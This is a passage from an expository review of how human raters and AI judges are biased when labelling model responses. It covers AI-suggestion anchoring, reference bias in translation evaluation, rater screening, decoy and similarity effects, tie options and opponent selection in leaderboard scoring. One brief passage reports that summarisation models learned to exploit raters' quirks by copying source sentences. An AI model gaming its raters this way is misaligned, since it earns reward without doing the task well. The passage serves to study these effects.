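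Berzak and colleagues also checked whether the parsers had improved the annotations. For each sentence, a student who had not worked on it ranked the competing versions without knowing their sources. These judges preferred the human version to the one based on Turbo in 62% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the type of annotation, and to the one based on RBG in 57% to 61%. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where a reviewer had approved an annotation that only one parser produced. It fell to 52% to 58% where both parsers had produced the same annotation, so agreement between them was a useful but imperfect sign of quality.

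### When the suggestion is wrong

A task with known correct answers can show whether people catch an AI's mistakes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that an AI had supposedly found in it, and participants marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these values themselves so they could control the errors.

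The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, which means that the researchers varied three things independently and created eight groups:

- **Corrections.** Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they called a suggestion wrong. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Bonuses.** Half the participants could earn an extra £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

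Everyone then checked seven more suggestions, four wrong and three correct, and the researchers measured performance on those.

Participants who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but it did not differ once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore made people more likely to accept suggestions, whether they were right or wrong. A preference task could create the same imbalance by asking for a written reason only when a rater overrides the AI's choice.

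The other two changes made little difference. Seeing three bad suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably more suspicious later, and seeing three good ones did not make them noticeably more complacent. The bonus had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was small and few people could win it, or perhaps because participants were already trying hard and their remaining errors came from the difficulty of the task.

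The second explanation, that more money does not help raters who lack the knowledge to check a suggestion, fits the kinds of errors people missed. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, which they could check by reading the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. For one table, the suggestion was correct but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

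Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Some participants had completed a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more negative views caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more of the correct ones. Only 1,230 people completed both the survey and the task. Those who had not taken the survey performed much like respondents with more favourable views of AI, so an ordinary group of crowdworkers may be fairly trusting of AI.

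The advantage of scepticism probably depends on how often the AI is wrong, and Beck and colleagues made it wrong in four of the seven cases they scored. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 25% of correct ones, while an enthusiast accepts 45% and rejects 15%. With four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, the sceptic's error rate is 28% and the enthusiast's is 32%. If only one suggestion in twenty is wrong, the sceptic's error rate is 25% and the enthusiast's is under 17%. Hiring only sceptics to review a model that is rarely wrong could therefore make the labels worse.

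Every group in this experiment received suggestions, so the results show how the design of a review task changes people's reactions to an AI, but not whether they would have done better without suggestions.

### The dispute over reference translations

Reference answers have a longer history in machine translation. They let a rater who speaks only English judge a translation from Chinese by comparing it with a professional's English version. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) calls this the main advantage of showing a reference, and warns that raters may give inflated scores to translations that happen to resemble the reference.

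Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether raters' scores depend on which reference translation they see. They divided 20 raters into four groups, which scored the same 100 machine translations from Chinese against different professional translations. Raters scored how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation conveyed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The groups' average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74.

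Raters gave the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average score of 3.4 when the reference translation was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.8 when it was "But you can't choose that." The researchers concluded that references strongly bias raters, and recommended that raters compare translations with the original text instead.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The original argument relied partly on raters agreeing more when they had the same reference (Cohen's kappa of 0.197) than when they had different ones (0.163). Ma and colleagues found calculation errors that had made the margins of uncertainty too narrow. The corrected margins overlapped.

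They also argued that the gaps between the groups' averages could reflect how strict the individual raters were. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 0.76 points, but raters within one group, who had all seen the same reference, differed by as much as 0.97. Each group had only five people, so one or two strict raters could lower its average considerably.

Ma and colleagues then ran a more direct test. They asked professional translators to correct each machine translation while looking at the original text. Crowdworkers scored each machine translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its corrected version. If references biased the crowdworkers, a good translation with unusual wording would score low against the ordinary reference and high against the corrected version.

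The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.885 for the Chinese translations and 0.854 for 70 translations from English into Spanish (1 would be perfect agreement). BLEU, an automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with the reference, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores based on corrected versions. People seem to have recognised different wordings of the same meaning much better than BLEU did.

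This test is more convincing than the original experiment because it combined at least 15 judgements for each translation. However, the translators who corrected the machine's output may have anchored on it, as Berzak's students did. Even so, the evidence for strong reference bias in translation is weak, and the 2016 averages should not serve as an estimate of its size. *REBEAL* (2026), a paper on translation metrics, still cites the 2016 experiment as evidence that references cause bias.

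A bad reference is a clearer danger. One of the two outliers in the test by Ma and colleagues came from a mistake in the reference. In the other, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both translations are defensible, but raters who saw only the reference marked the machine's version down. *REBEAL* adds that human references are no longer the best translations. A rater who follows a weaker reference may penalise a system for improving on it.

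Reference answers suit translation unusually well, because every good translation should have the same meaning. But two good answers to "Why do leaves turn red?" can cover different facts at different lengths. A rater who sees a three-sentence reference may conclude that a longer answer's extra paragraphs are unnecessary, even though the instructions don't cover length.

### Naming the source

The two lists in Schroeder's experiment differed only in whether they mentioned AI, so comparing them is a small test of source labels. Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful in both cases, and most of GPT-4's labels won a majority under either heading. The words "from AI" seem to have made little difference on average. Some people may have assumed that the unlabelled list also came from a computer.

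An average can also hide opposite reactions. In Beck's experiment, where every suggestion carried an AI label, people who liked AI accepted more of its mistakes than people who distrusted it. If a label makes enthusiasts more trusting and sceptics less so, the effects may cancel out in a mixed group of raters but produce a clear bias in a group made up mostly of one type.

Neither experiment showed raters a system's name above one of two competing responses. A brand could influence raters more than the word "AI", because they may already have an opinion of the company or know that it is their client. Knowing who built a system affected comparisons in the experiment by Dell and others, but people probably feel less pressure from a name on a screen than from an interviewer.

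### Selecting and correcting raters

Organisers can influence labels without revealing answers during the task by hiring people who already tend to give the expected ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two common standards for screening raters: how often they agree with one another, and how often they agree with experts.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to find contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful responses. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the researchers labelled a small amount of data themselves and measured how often candidates agreed with them. The survey also describes a stricter practice, in which researchers pick the best performers, such as those with high agreement, as "super raters".

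This kind of screening removes people who click at random, misread prompts or fail to notice dangerous advice. It also makes sense when the criterion is prescriptive, because the people who wrote a rule are well placed to judge whether someone has understood it. But disagreement lowers a rater's agreement score just as much when it comes from a difference in taste as when it comes from carelessness.

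A screening test might have 20 pairs of responses. In ten pairs, one response is plainly better, and any careful candidate agrees with the researchers on nine. In the other ten, the responses are equally good but differ in length, and the researchers always prefer the shorter one. A careful candidate who likes short answers agrees on eight of these and scores 17, while an equally careful candidate who likes detail agrees on three and scores 12. If the pass mark is 15, only the first candidate passes.

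If half the applicants are of each type, an unscreened group would choose the shorter response in 55% of such pairs, and the screened group would choose it in 80%. The labels would reflect the researchers' taste, even though each rater reported an honest preference and no instruction mentioned length.

Researchers' own disagreements show how much taste can matter. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI project, raters chose the best of four short texts. The researchers taught the task through written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of these four-way choices, compared with 25% expected by chance. They agreed with the hired raters on 38% of choices for positive sentiment and 46% for summaries.

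At that rate, a colleague of the person who wrote the answer key would be marked wrong on about four in ten ordinary questions. A screening test can avoid this by using only clear-cut cases, but then it can't show whether candidates would judge close cases the way the researchers want.

To check whether their main result depended on the people they had selected, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test. None of its members had produced training data. This group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened contractors, so high agreement did not require screening.

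One model was much better in this comparison, so the check is less informative about closely matched pairs. Both groups were also recruited from the same suppliers, so they may have had similar backgrounds.

Training continues after raters are hired. The InstructGPT researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, which is a sensible way to clear up confusion but can also spread the researchers' own verdicts. If a contractor asks about the two answers on leaves, the reply "Count length against an answer only when it repeats itself" clarifies the criterion. The reply "We would pick A" gives everyone in the room an expected answer but no rule they can apply to other comparisons.

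Gold questions, which are items with a known answer that organisers mix into ordinary work to catch careless raters, raise a similar problem. If raters see which answers the organisers marked wrong, they can learn what the organisers prefer and apply those preferences to every other item. A rater who loses points for choosing detailed answers has good reason to choose short ones from then on.

Fear of rejection is a likely motive here, but the experiments on suggestions did not test it. Beck's participants could miss out on a £0.75 bonus, which is very different from losing a regular source of income. The bonus also rewarded accuracy on questions with objective answers, whereas a gold question about helpfulness rewards correctly guessing what the organisers think.

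Some quality checks avoid teaching raters the researchers' opinions. Schroeder and colleagues built their understanding questions from quotes on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had independently agreed (13 or 14 out of 15 people for the New York quotes). Ma and colleagues used translation ratings that had been checked for whether each judge's ratings were consistent with one another, so a judge with unusual but steady preferences could pass.

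The choice of raters also matters when developers evaluate the finished model. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to use the same raters for training and evaluation, because the model learns to exploit quirks in their judgements. Their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and raters liked the results. The researchers suspected that some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If the same people evaluated the summaries, they would reward copying again.

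### When raters need help

Withholding help can also produce bad labels. In Beck's experiment, most people missed errors that depended on understanding the definitions, and similar problems will arise when raters judge advanced mathematics or medical advice. In translation, Ma and colleagues argue that removing the reference would make the task slower and harder, and would limit it to people who know both languages. Raters may need less help than this suggests, however. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that raters who worked without the source text reached outcomes comparable to those of bilingual raters who had it.

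Whether showing raters a suggested answer improves their labels depends partly on how accurate they are without it. Suppose an AI picks the correct response in 90% of difficult pairs and raters always accept its suggestion, so their labels are 90% accurate. Without the suggestion, a majority vote of five independent raters who are each right 60% of the time would be correct in about 68% of pairs, so showing it would improve the labels. If each rater were right 80% of the time, the majority would be correct in about 94% of pairs, and showing the suggestion would make the labels worse.

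A vote can cancel out the mistakes of independent raters because they make different ones, but raters who copy the AI all make the same mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite research by Fort and Sagot in which people's errors were more systematic when they corrected a machine's annotations than when they worked from scratch.

The quality of the suggestions may also explain why researchers have reached different conclusions about correcting a machine's output. The team behind the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated English, found in 1993 that correcting automatic part-of-speech labels was faster than labelling from scratch and gave more consistent and accurate results. Berzak's students corrected the output of parsers that were trained on web text but applied to learners' essays full of grammatical mistakes, and a tool is more likely to mislead the people who check it when the material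 is unfamiliar to it.

Showing raters a reference is easiest to justify when the criterion has a checkable answer. If the solution to a maths problem is 17 and one response gives 19, a rater who cannot solve the problem can use the reference to reject the wrong response. This influence is intended, so it is not contamination. The same reference could still mislead a rater asked which response has better reasoning, because a response can reach 17 through a bad argument.

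An AI critique can be more useful than a verdict alone because it gives the rater a specific claim to check, but it can also make a mistaken verdict more persuasive. Beck and colleagues cite work by Spitzer and others in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. A note saying that answer B is wrong about a pigment helps a rater who can look the pigment up, but a rater without the time or knowledge to do so has to take the AI's word for it.

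## How the options shown together change a choice

A rater's choice between two responses can also depend on the other responses shown with them. Suppose a rater can't decide between the short answer about autumn leaves and the careful long one, and then sees another long answer full of repetition and mistakes. The careful long answer may now look better by contrast, although neither of the first two answers has changed. The responses a rater sees together in one judgement are the comparison set, and a context effect is a change in the preference between two of them caused by the others.

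### Two tests of consistent choice

Choice theorists use two conditions to detect context effects. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the ratio of choices between A and B be the same whether or not C is available. Regularity, a weaker condition, requires only that adding C never raise A's share.

Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. The organisers then add C, which is worse than A in every respect, and 5% of raters choose it.

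| Comparison set | A | B | C | Independence | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50% | 50% | | | |
| C added, first outcome | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | Holds | Holds |
| C added, second outcome | 50% | 45% | 5% | Fails | Holds |
| C added, third outcome | 60% | 35% | 5% | Fails | Fails |

In the last row, the ratio of A to B rises from 1 to about 1.7, which breaks independence. A's rise from 50% to 60% breaks regularity. B's fall from 50% to 35% is compatible with regularity, because a new option may take choices from an old one, but it also raises the ratio.

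A failure of regularity is stronger evidence than a failure of independence that context has influenced individual raters, because independence can fail even if nobody changes their mind. If every rater had a fixed ranking of the three responses, adding C could take votes from A but never give it any, because nobody who ranked B above A would have a reason to switch. A's extra ten points therefore mean that at least one rater in ten changed their mind about A and B.

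The Bradley–Terry model assumes independence when developers extend it to sets of more than two responses. Each response's chance of winning is the exponential of its score r divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole set, so the ratio of A's chance to B's is exp(r(A) − r(B)), whatever C's score is. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) points out that RLHF algorithms rely on this independence assumption although people's preferences between texts do not satisfy it. Some newer choice models drop the assumption. In *DeepHalo* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues let an option's score depend on the other options in the set.

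### Attraction, compromise and similarity

The last row of the table shows the attraction effect, also known as the decoy effect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* with a shopper who is undecided between a half-litre bottle of water for $1.19 and a similar bottle of Coke for $1.99. Adding a quarter-litre bottle of water for $1.09 makes the larger water look like a bargain. Hardly anyone buys the small bottle, but its presence can lead more shoppers to choose the larger water.

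*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a classic experiment by Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) in which people chose between two products described by attributes such as price and quality. Others also saw a decoy that was worse than one product on every attribute but at least as good as the other on at least one. With model responses, the decoy could be a sloppy long answer shown with a careful long answer and a short one. The sloppy answer is less accurate than the careful one and no longer, but it has more detail than the short one.

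The compromise effect favours middle options. Someone choosing between a three-sentence answer and a one-page answer may find a page excessive, but it looks moderate once there is also a four-page answer. The same could happen with safety. If a rater is comparing full instructions for a risky chemistry experiment with an answer that covers only the safe steps, adding a flat refusal makes the partial answer the middle option. The partial answer may then gain support, even though the refusal adds no information about the chemistry.

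The similarity effect lowers the share of choices that each of several similar options receives. *RLHF and IIA* gives the example of someone choosing between the words "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" should not make "dog" less likely, because "feline" competes almost entirely with "cat". Similarly, if half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, a short answer and a long answer get 50% each. Adding an equally good near-copy of the long answer changes the shares to 50%, 25% and 25%. The short answer then has twice the support of either long answer, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

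Adding a second long answer could therefore help or hurt the first, depending on whether raters notice that the second is worse. In the last example, a label that records only each rater's favourite makes the short answer look stronger. A complete ranking avoids this problem because half the raters still place the original long answer above the short one. However, a ranking does not prevent bias from attraction, which changes how raters order the two original answers.

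### How far the attraction effect applies to text

Critics of the attraction effect argue that it often shrinks or vanishes when people see realistic options rather than lists of numbers. The decoy's placement also matters. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research in which a poorly placed decoy made the effect in people look negligible, or even reversed it.

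Both points are reasons to doubt that text responses would produce a strong effect. A shopper can see at a glance that one bottle holds half as much water for nearly the same price, but a rater has to read two long answers and find the mistakes in one before it can work as a decoy. If the mistakes are subtle, the rater may think the answers are equally good, and the similarity effect might then occur instead. Raters can also disagree about which answer is worse, because responses don't come with accuracy scores.

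The closest experiment with text nevertheless found a large shift. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rank three documents by their relevance to a search topic. Document A was relevant and B was not. The third document was either similar to B but a worse match for the topic, or an irrelevant document that resembled neither A nor B, depending on the condition. Eickhoff drew 50 relevant documents from each of three collections (web pages, news and medical articles) and built a set around each one.

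B came first in 12% of rankings when shown with the unrelated document and in 35% when shown with the decoy. Only A was relevant, so these extra first places were mistakes. If the decoy had simply split votes with B, B would have come first less often, so the result suggests attraction.

Both conditions had three documents, so the experiment shows that the third one mattered but can't show whether B gained support compared with a choice between only A and B. Another possible explanation is that two documents on the same subject may have led some workers to think the searcher wanted that subject. In a larger test, labels from the decoy task matched expert judgements 71% of the time, compared with 79% for a plain yes-or-no question about each document. Some of that gap probably comes from the format, because Eickhoff counted only the top-ranked document in each set of three as relevant.

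Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in people's ordinary use of search engines. In logs from three user studies with 2,685 queries, they found 792 documents that appeared near a decoy, meaning a similar but much less relevant document. People were more likely to click on these 792 documents than on comparable documents without a decoy, and they rated them as more useful. The logs are observational, so some other feature of the results pages could have contributed to the difference.

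In one of the three datasets, documents with decoys got more clicks and higher usefulness scores when the task was easier. People who knew less about the topic also scored these documents higher. Expert raters might therefore be less susceptible to decoys than novices, but making the task easier might not reduce their effect. This part of the analysis covered only six topics.

No published experiment appears to have added a decoy to a pair of chatbot responses and measured whether human raters change their preference. Eickhoff's experiment is the best substitute, because workers read text and ranked it as some RLHF raters do. However, they judged relevance to a search topic, which is a narrower question than helpfulness, so the 23-point shift should not be used as an estimate for preference labels. The attraction effect could plausibly bias RLHF data, but nobody knows by how much.

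### Human votes between similar chatbots

The evidence on similarity is better. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Arena. The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot one score, so two chatbots' results against other opponents predict how they should do against each other. Those results predicted that Meta's Llama 3 70B would beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of votes that were not ties, but the 70B version won 64.7% of the 7,797 such votes.

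The pattern held for related models in general. When voters compared two versions of the same model, their votes were as one-sided as a 37% larger gap between the models' scores would predict. A gap that much larger turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The equivalent increase was 26% for two sizes of one generation and 12% for other models from the same company.

One explanation is that near-copies share most of their features, so the few differences decide the vote. If two answers have the same facts and layout, a closing joke could decide between them, but it would count for little against an answer in a different style. In Arena votes from 2025, similar wording between two models' answers predicted the effect much better than how the models were related, which added little once the researchers accounted for wording. In votes from 2024, how the models were related still improved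 the prediction. The data can't show whether individual voters judge this way, because different people vote on different prompts. The effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, because most votes are between unrelated models.

These votes involved only two answers at a time. For larger sets, Bakshi and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen. A near-copy clearly reduced support for the option it resembled in only one case, that of Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. This is the closest to direct human evidence on larger sets of chatbot responses, but it concerns similarity rather than decoys.

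### AI judges and the third response

Researchers can test AI judges much more cheaply. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave two Llama 3 models sets of three responses from a public dataset. They then replaced one response and checked whether the judge reversed its ranking of the other two.

| Judge | Replaced response came last | Replaced response came first |
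|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% reversed | 17.0% reversed |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% reversed | 13.5% reversed |

The larger model was more consistent, and replacing the first response caused more reversals than replacing the last. The rates were slightly lower, at 6.0% to 14.6%, when the judges assessed only how well the responses followed instructions.

The researchers do not report giving a judge the same three responses twice, so there is no baseline for random variation. Small amounts of randomness can produce reversal rates this high. Even with no context effect, a judge that put A above B 95% of the time would contradict itself between two runs 9.5% of the time. The higher rates for the first position suggest that randomness does not explain all the reversals, but changing the layout also moved A and B to different positions. It's safest to treat 7.1% to 17.0% as rates of inconsistency,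 some unknown part of which comes from the third response.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) supplies the missing baseline for a different task. The researchers compared the answers of Jev, a commercial model that picks among options, with the variation between identical calls. Every type of added option changed the relative odds of the original options. In one dataset of banking queries, the top choice changed in 5% to 6% of cases when an ordinary option was added, and in 15% when the new option was a near-copy of an existing one. On contested items, the figures were 14% to 16% and 31%. An option that resembled the wrong answer mostly took probability from that answer, a similarity effect.

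Bakshi and colleagues tested how similarity between chatbot answers affects choices. Four AI judges chose the best of three answers to 200 Arena prompts. Two answers came from unrelated models, A and B, and the third came from either a close relative of A or an unrelated model of about the same strength. Including the relative instead of the unrelated model raised B's odds against A by about 10%, enough to turn an even split into roughly 52.5% to 47.5% in B's favor.

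This figure combines choices from all the prompts, and related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was about a third as large and could have been zero. Only two of the four judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear effect. The third answer seems to affect some AI judges' choices, but usually not by much.

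Evidence on decoys is mixed. The study of hiring decisions found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured a job candidate more often when a clearly inferior version of that candidate was also an option. Itzhak and colleagues had several older models choose between products, and measured how adding a decoy changed the share of choices going to the target, the product the decoy resembled. For Mistral-Instruct, the target's share rose by 24 points when the target was the more expensive product, which clearly violates regularity. For Flan-T5, it fell by 18 points when the target was the expensive product and rose by 20 points when it was the cheap one. That looks more like a growing preference for cheap products than an attraction effect.

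The decoy effect is easiest to produce with options like job candidates and phones with listed attributes. These results show that the effect can occur in a language model, but not how often it would occur in a choice between two essays.

### Judging responses together or separately

Seeing two responses together can change which one a rater prefers. A rater may think a list of five causes of the First World War is complete until they see a list of eight. They can recognise a friendly tone without a comparison. A friendly answer with five causes could therefore score higher than a dry answer with eight when raters see them separately, but lose when they see them side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this kind of reversal between direct choices and numerical ratings as one reason to doubt that preference labels always record a settled preference.

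Neither rating answers one at a time nor comparing them is right for every purpose. Most users see only one answer, so raters who compare two may reward differences that no user would notice. But raters who compare answers can also notice that one has left out an important warning, which a user reading that answer alone would have no way of knowing.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested both methods on the same people. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data and recruited 33 computer science students. Each student rated 80 responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in 40 pairs, where they could choose either response or neither. In the instructions, the researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word open to interpretation.

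The researchers turned each student's two ratings into a preference and checked it against the direct comparison. The two methods agreed in 60% of cases. In 28%, the student had a preference under one method but not the other. In 12%, the student rated one response higher but chose the other when they appeared together.

The students did not repeat either task, so some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, the reversals were more than half as common as disagreements between two students comparing the same pair, who chose opposite responses in 19% of cases.

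Students in this study did not agree more when they compared responses than when they rated them individually, although developers often prefer comparisons because they expect more agreement. Agreement on the size of scores was slightly higher for individual ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.48) than for comparisons (0.43), and agreement on which response was better was about the same. Only about a quarter of the items that were highly contentious under one method were also contentious under the other, so filtering out "ambiguous" pairs would remove different data depending on the method used.

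### Stylistic changes and paired judgements

Tripathi and colleagues compared the two methods using AI judges and found a much larger difference in how easily style could sway the result. They recorded which response each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions. Then they had an OpenAI model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. In one rewritten answer to an arithmetic problem, the model called it "indisputable" that 15 people had boarded a bus.

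The rewritten response became the winner in about 35% of paired judgements. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the preference flipped in only about 9% of cases. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, and all showed a similar gap, with flip rates of 25.5% to 42.5% for pairs and 7% to 12% for separate scores. The paired test averaged the judge's probabilities for each verdict over both orders of the responses, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the gap.

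A flip on MT-Bench may be justified, because many of its questions are open-ended and a confident explanation may be better than a hesitant one. The researchers therefore ran a second test with a criterion that was easy to check. Each of 400 prompts came with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain words, and the judges had to decide which response followed the rules better.

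When a response broke one or two of the three rules but sounded assertive, judges comparing pairs became much worse at preferring the response that followed all three. When they scored each response separately, they remained about as accurate as before. This accuracy makes the 9% figure more convincing, because a judge that gave every response the same score would never change its preference but would also be useless.

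In a final test, the researchers made answers from the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and recalculated a leaderboard. When judges compared answers in pairs, the three chatbots climbed considerably, although their answers were no more accurate. The rankings changed less when judges scored each answer separately. All the judges were open models from 2024, and the researchers excluded GPT judges partly because of their strong bias towards certain positions. The exact percentages may not apply to newer judges or to people.

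### Rankings split into pairs

Some projects, such as InstructGPT, have raters rank more than two responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for a set of nine. This saves a lot of reading, because a rater who compared those 36 pairs separately would have to read each response eight times.

Splitting a ranking into pairs removes the context in which the rater judged them. Suppose a rater ranks four responses and places the careful long answer above the short one because a sloppy long answer made the careful one look good. The reward model receives the label "careful long answer beats short answer" as if the rater had seen only those two. Eickhoff's workers also ranked their documents, so his result suggests that ranking does not prevent other options from influencing a preference.

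The 36 labels also carry less information than 36 independent ones. Each response in a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so a rater who misreads one response could get as many as eight labels wrong. In separate comparisons, Tripathi's judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for the 70B model. A rater who has to rank the responses cannot record such a contradiction, so the labels may look more consistent than the judgements behind them.

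Varied contexts could reduce the harm. If A appears beside many different responses, effects that favour it in one set may partly cancel out effects that hurt it in another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But a project that shows each set to one rater once can't tell a 75% preference from a certain one. Dsouza and Kovatchev note that most recent work uses only two responses at a time, which removes the third option but leaves the effects of judging two responses together. (Which responses organisers choose to pair is a separate source of bias.)

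### When raters cannot call a tie

Raters often have no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose "none" in 20% of comparisons. In the Arena data, voters called a tie in 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% between versions of the same model. When they did not tie, versions of the same model were also more likely to produce a one-sided result.

A task without a tie option turns judgements of equal quality into wins. Random choices would only add noise, but raters looking for a reason to choose will probably use any difference they can see. Suppose a long and a short response are equally good in 40 of 100 pairs, and each is better in 30. If raters pick the longer response in three-quarters of the equal pairs, it wins 60 of the 100 comparisons. Longer responses then appear to be better, although the raters found no overall difference in quality.

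Without a "both bad" option, raters must choose an answer even when both are harmful. For example, two answers about a medicine might both recommend a dangerous dose, with one worded more politely. A rater will probably choose the polite one, and the label will look the same as one from a choice between two excellent answers. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between scores, training on this label teaches the reward model to favour politeness but not to avoid the dangerous dose. With a "both bad" option, the organisers could remove the pair or ask an expert to write a safe answer.

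Some instructions for AI judges also lack a tie option. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes a prompt that asks a judge to compare three answers but lets it answer only that A, B or C is better. The prompt still refers to "two AI assistants", apparently because someone adapted it from a version for pairs.

Judges may not declare a tie even when they have the option. In Tripathi's formatting test, which allowed ties, some pairs were equally good by design because both responses followed every rule. The judges declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of those pairs, but when they scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 84.6% to 93.2%. Newer models can have a similar problem. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 85.8% of pairs that were otherwise equivalent. Claude did so in 50.9% and DeepSeek in 47.2%,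 so the strength of this preference depends heavily on the judge.

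## How the selection of comparisons skews scores and training data

Suppose a chatbot wins 80% of its comparisons with weak opponents and 45% of its comparisons with strong ones. If 90% of its opponents are weak, its win rate is 76.5%. If only half are weak, its win rate is 62.5%. The difference comes entirely from the comparison pool, the whole collection of pairings behind a score, because the chatbot's quality and the raters' standards are the same in both cases.

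This can rank the worse system first. A rival that wins 85% of the time against weak opponents and 55% against strong ones does better than the first chatbot against both. But if half the rival's opponents are strong, its overall win rate is 70%, below the first chatbot's 76.5% against mostly weak ones. This can happen even if every vote is careful and honest.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit corrects

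The Bradley–Terry model deals with this problem by scoring the opponents too. An 80% win rate puts the first chatbot's score 1.39 above the weak opponents' scores, and a 45% win rate puts it 0.20 below the strong opponents' scores. The strong opponents should therefore score 1.59 above the weak ones and beat them 83% of the time. If raters' choices fit that prediction, the chatbot will get about the same score whichever opponents it is compared with.

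Uneven pairing then mainly affects precision. If 900 of the chatbot's 1,000 comparisons are with weak opponents, only 100 measure how it does against strong ones, and the 45% figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 500 comparisons of each kind, the standard error is about 2 points.

The correction fails when one score per system can't describe people's preferences. Imagine that raters prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons because A is more accurate, B to C in 70% because B is clearer, and C to A in 70% because C is friendlier. No ranking fits all three results. With equal numbers of each pairing, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the three systems the same score. If 800 of 1,000 comparisons involve one pair and 100 involve each of the others, the fit produces a ranking that depends on which pair it is:

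| Most common pairing | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | B |
| B and C | B | A | C |
| C and A | C | B | A |

In the first row, the fitted scores imply that A beats C 58% of the time, but raters chose C in 70% of the comparisons between A and C. More votes in the same proportions would leave this ranking unchanged and only reduce its estimated uncertainty.

The choice of comparisons can skew scores even when preferences don't form a full cycle. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between related models are unusually one-sided, so a large model that was often compared with a smaller one from the same family would score higher as a result.

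### Opponents in translation contests

Translation researchers argued about opponent selection long before chatbot leaderboards existed. In the 2010 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation contest, annotators ranked the output of five randomly chosen systems at a time. A system's official score was the share of its pairwise comparisons in which it beat or tied with the other system. To check for careless annotators, the organisers also entered the professional translation as if it were another system.

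Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, pointed out that a system's score depended partly on which translations it happened to be compared with. In the English–Czech contest, the professional translation won or tied 95.9% of its comparisons, so systems rarely beat it. For English–German, systems that were compared with the professional translation more often tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.433).

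Comparisons with the professional translation can bias scores in principle, but the effect here was probably tiny and can explain little of that correlation. The professional translation appeared in between about 19% and 26% of the sets in which each English–German system competed, and only one of a system's four comparisons in such a set was against it. The extra losses from meeting it in 26% of sets rather than 19% would lower an average system's score by less than one percentage point, while scores in the contest differed by tens of points. The correlation across all language pairs was only −0.107, and for Spanish–English it was positive.

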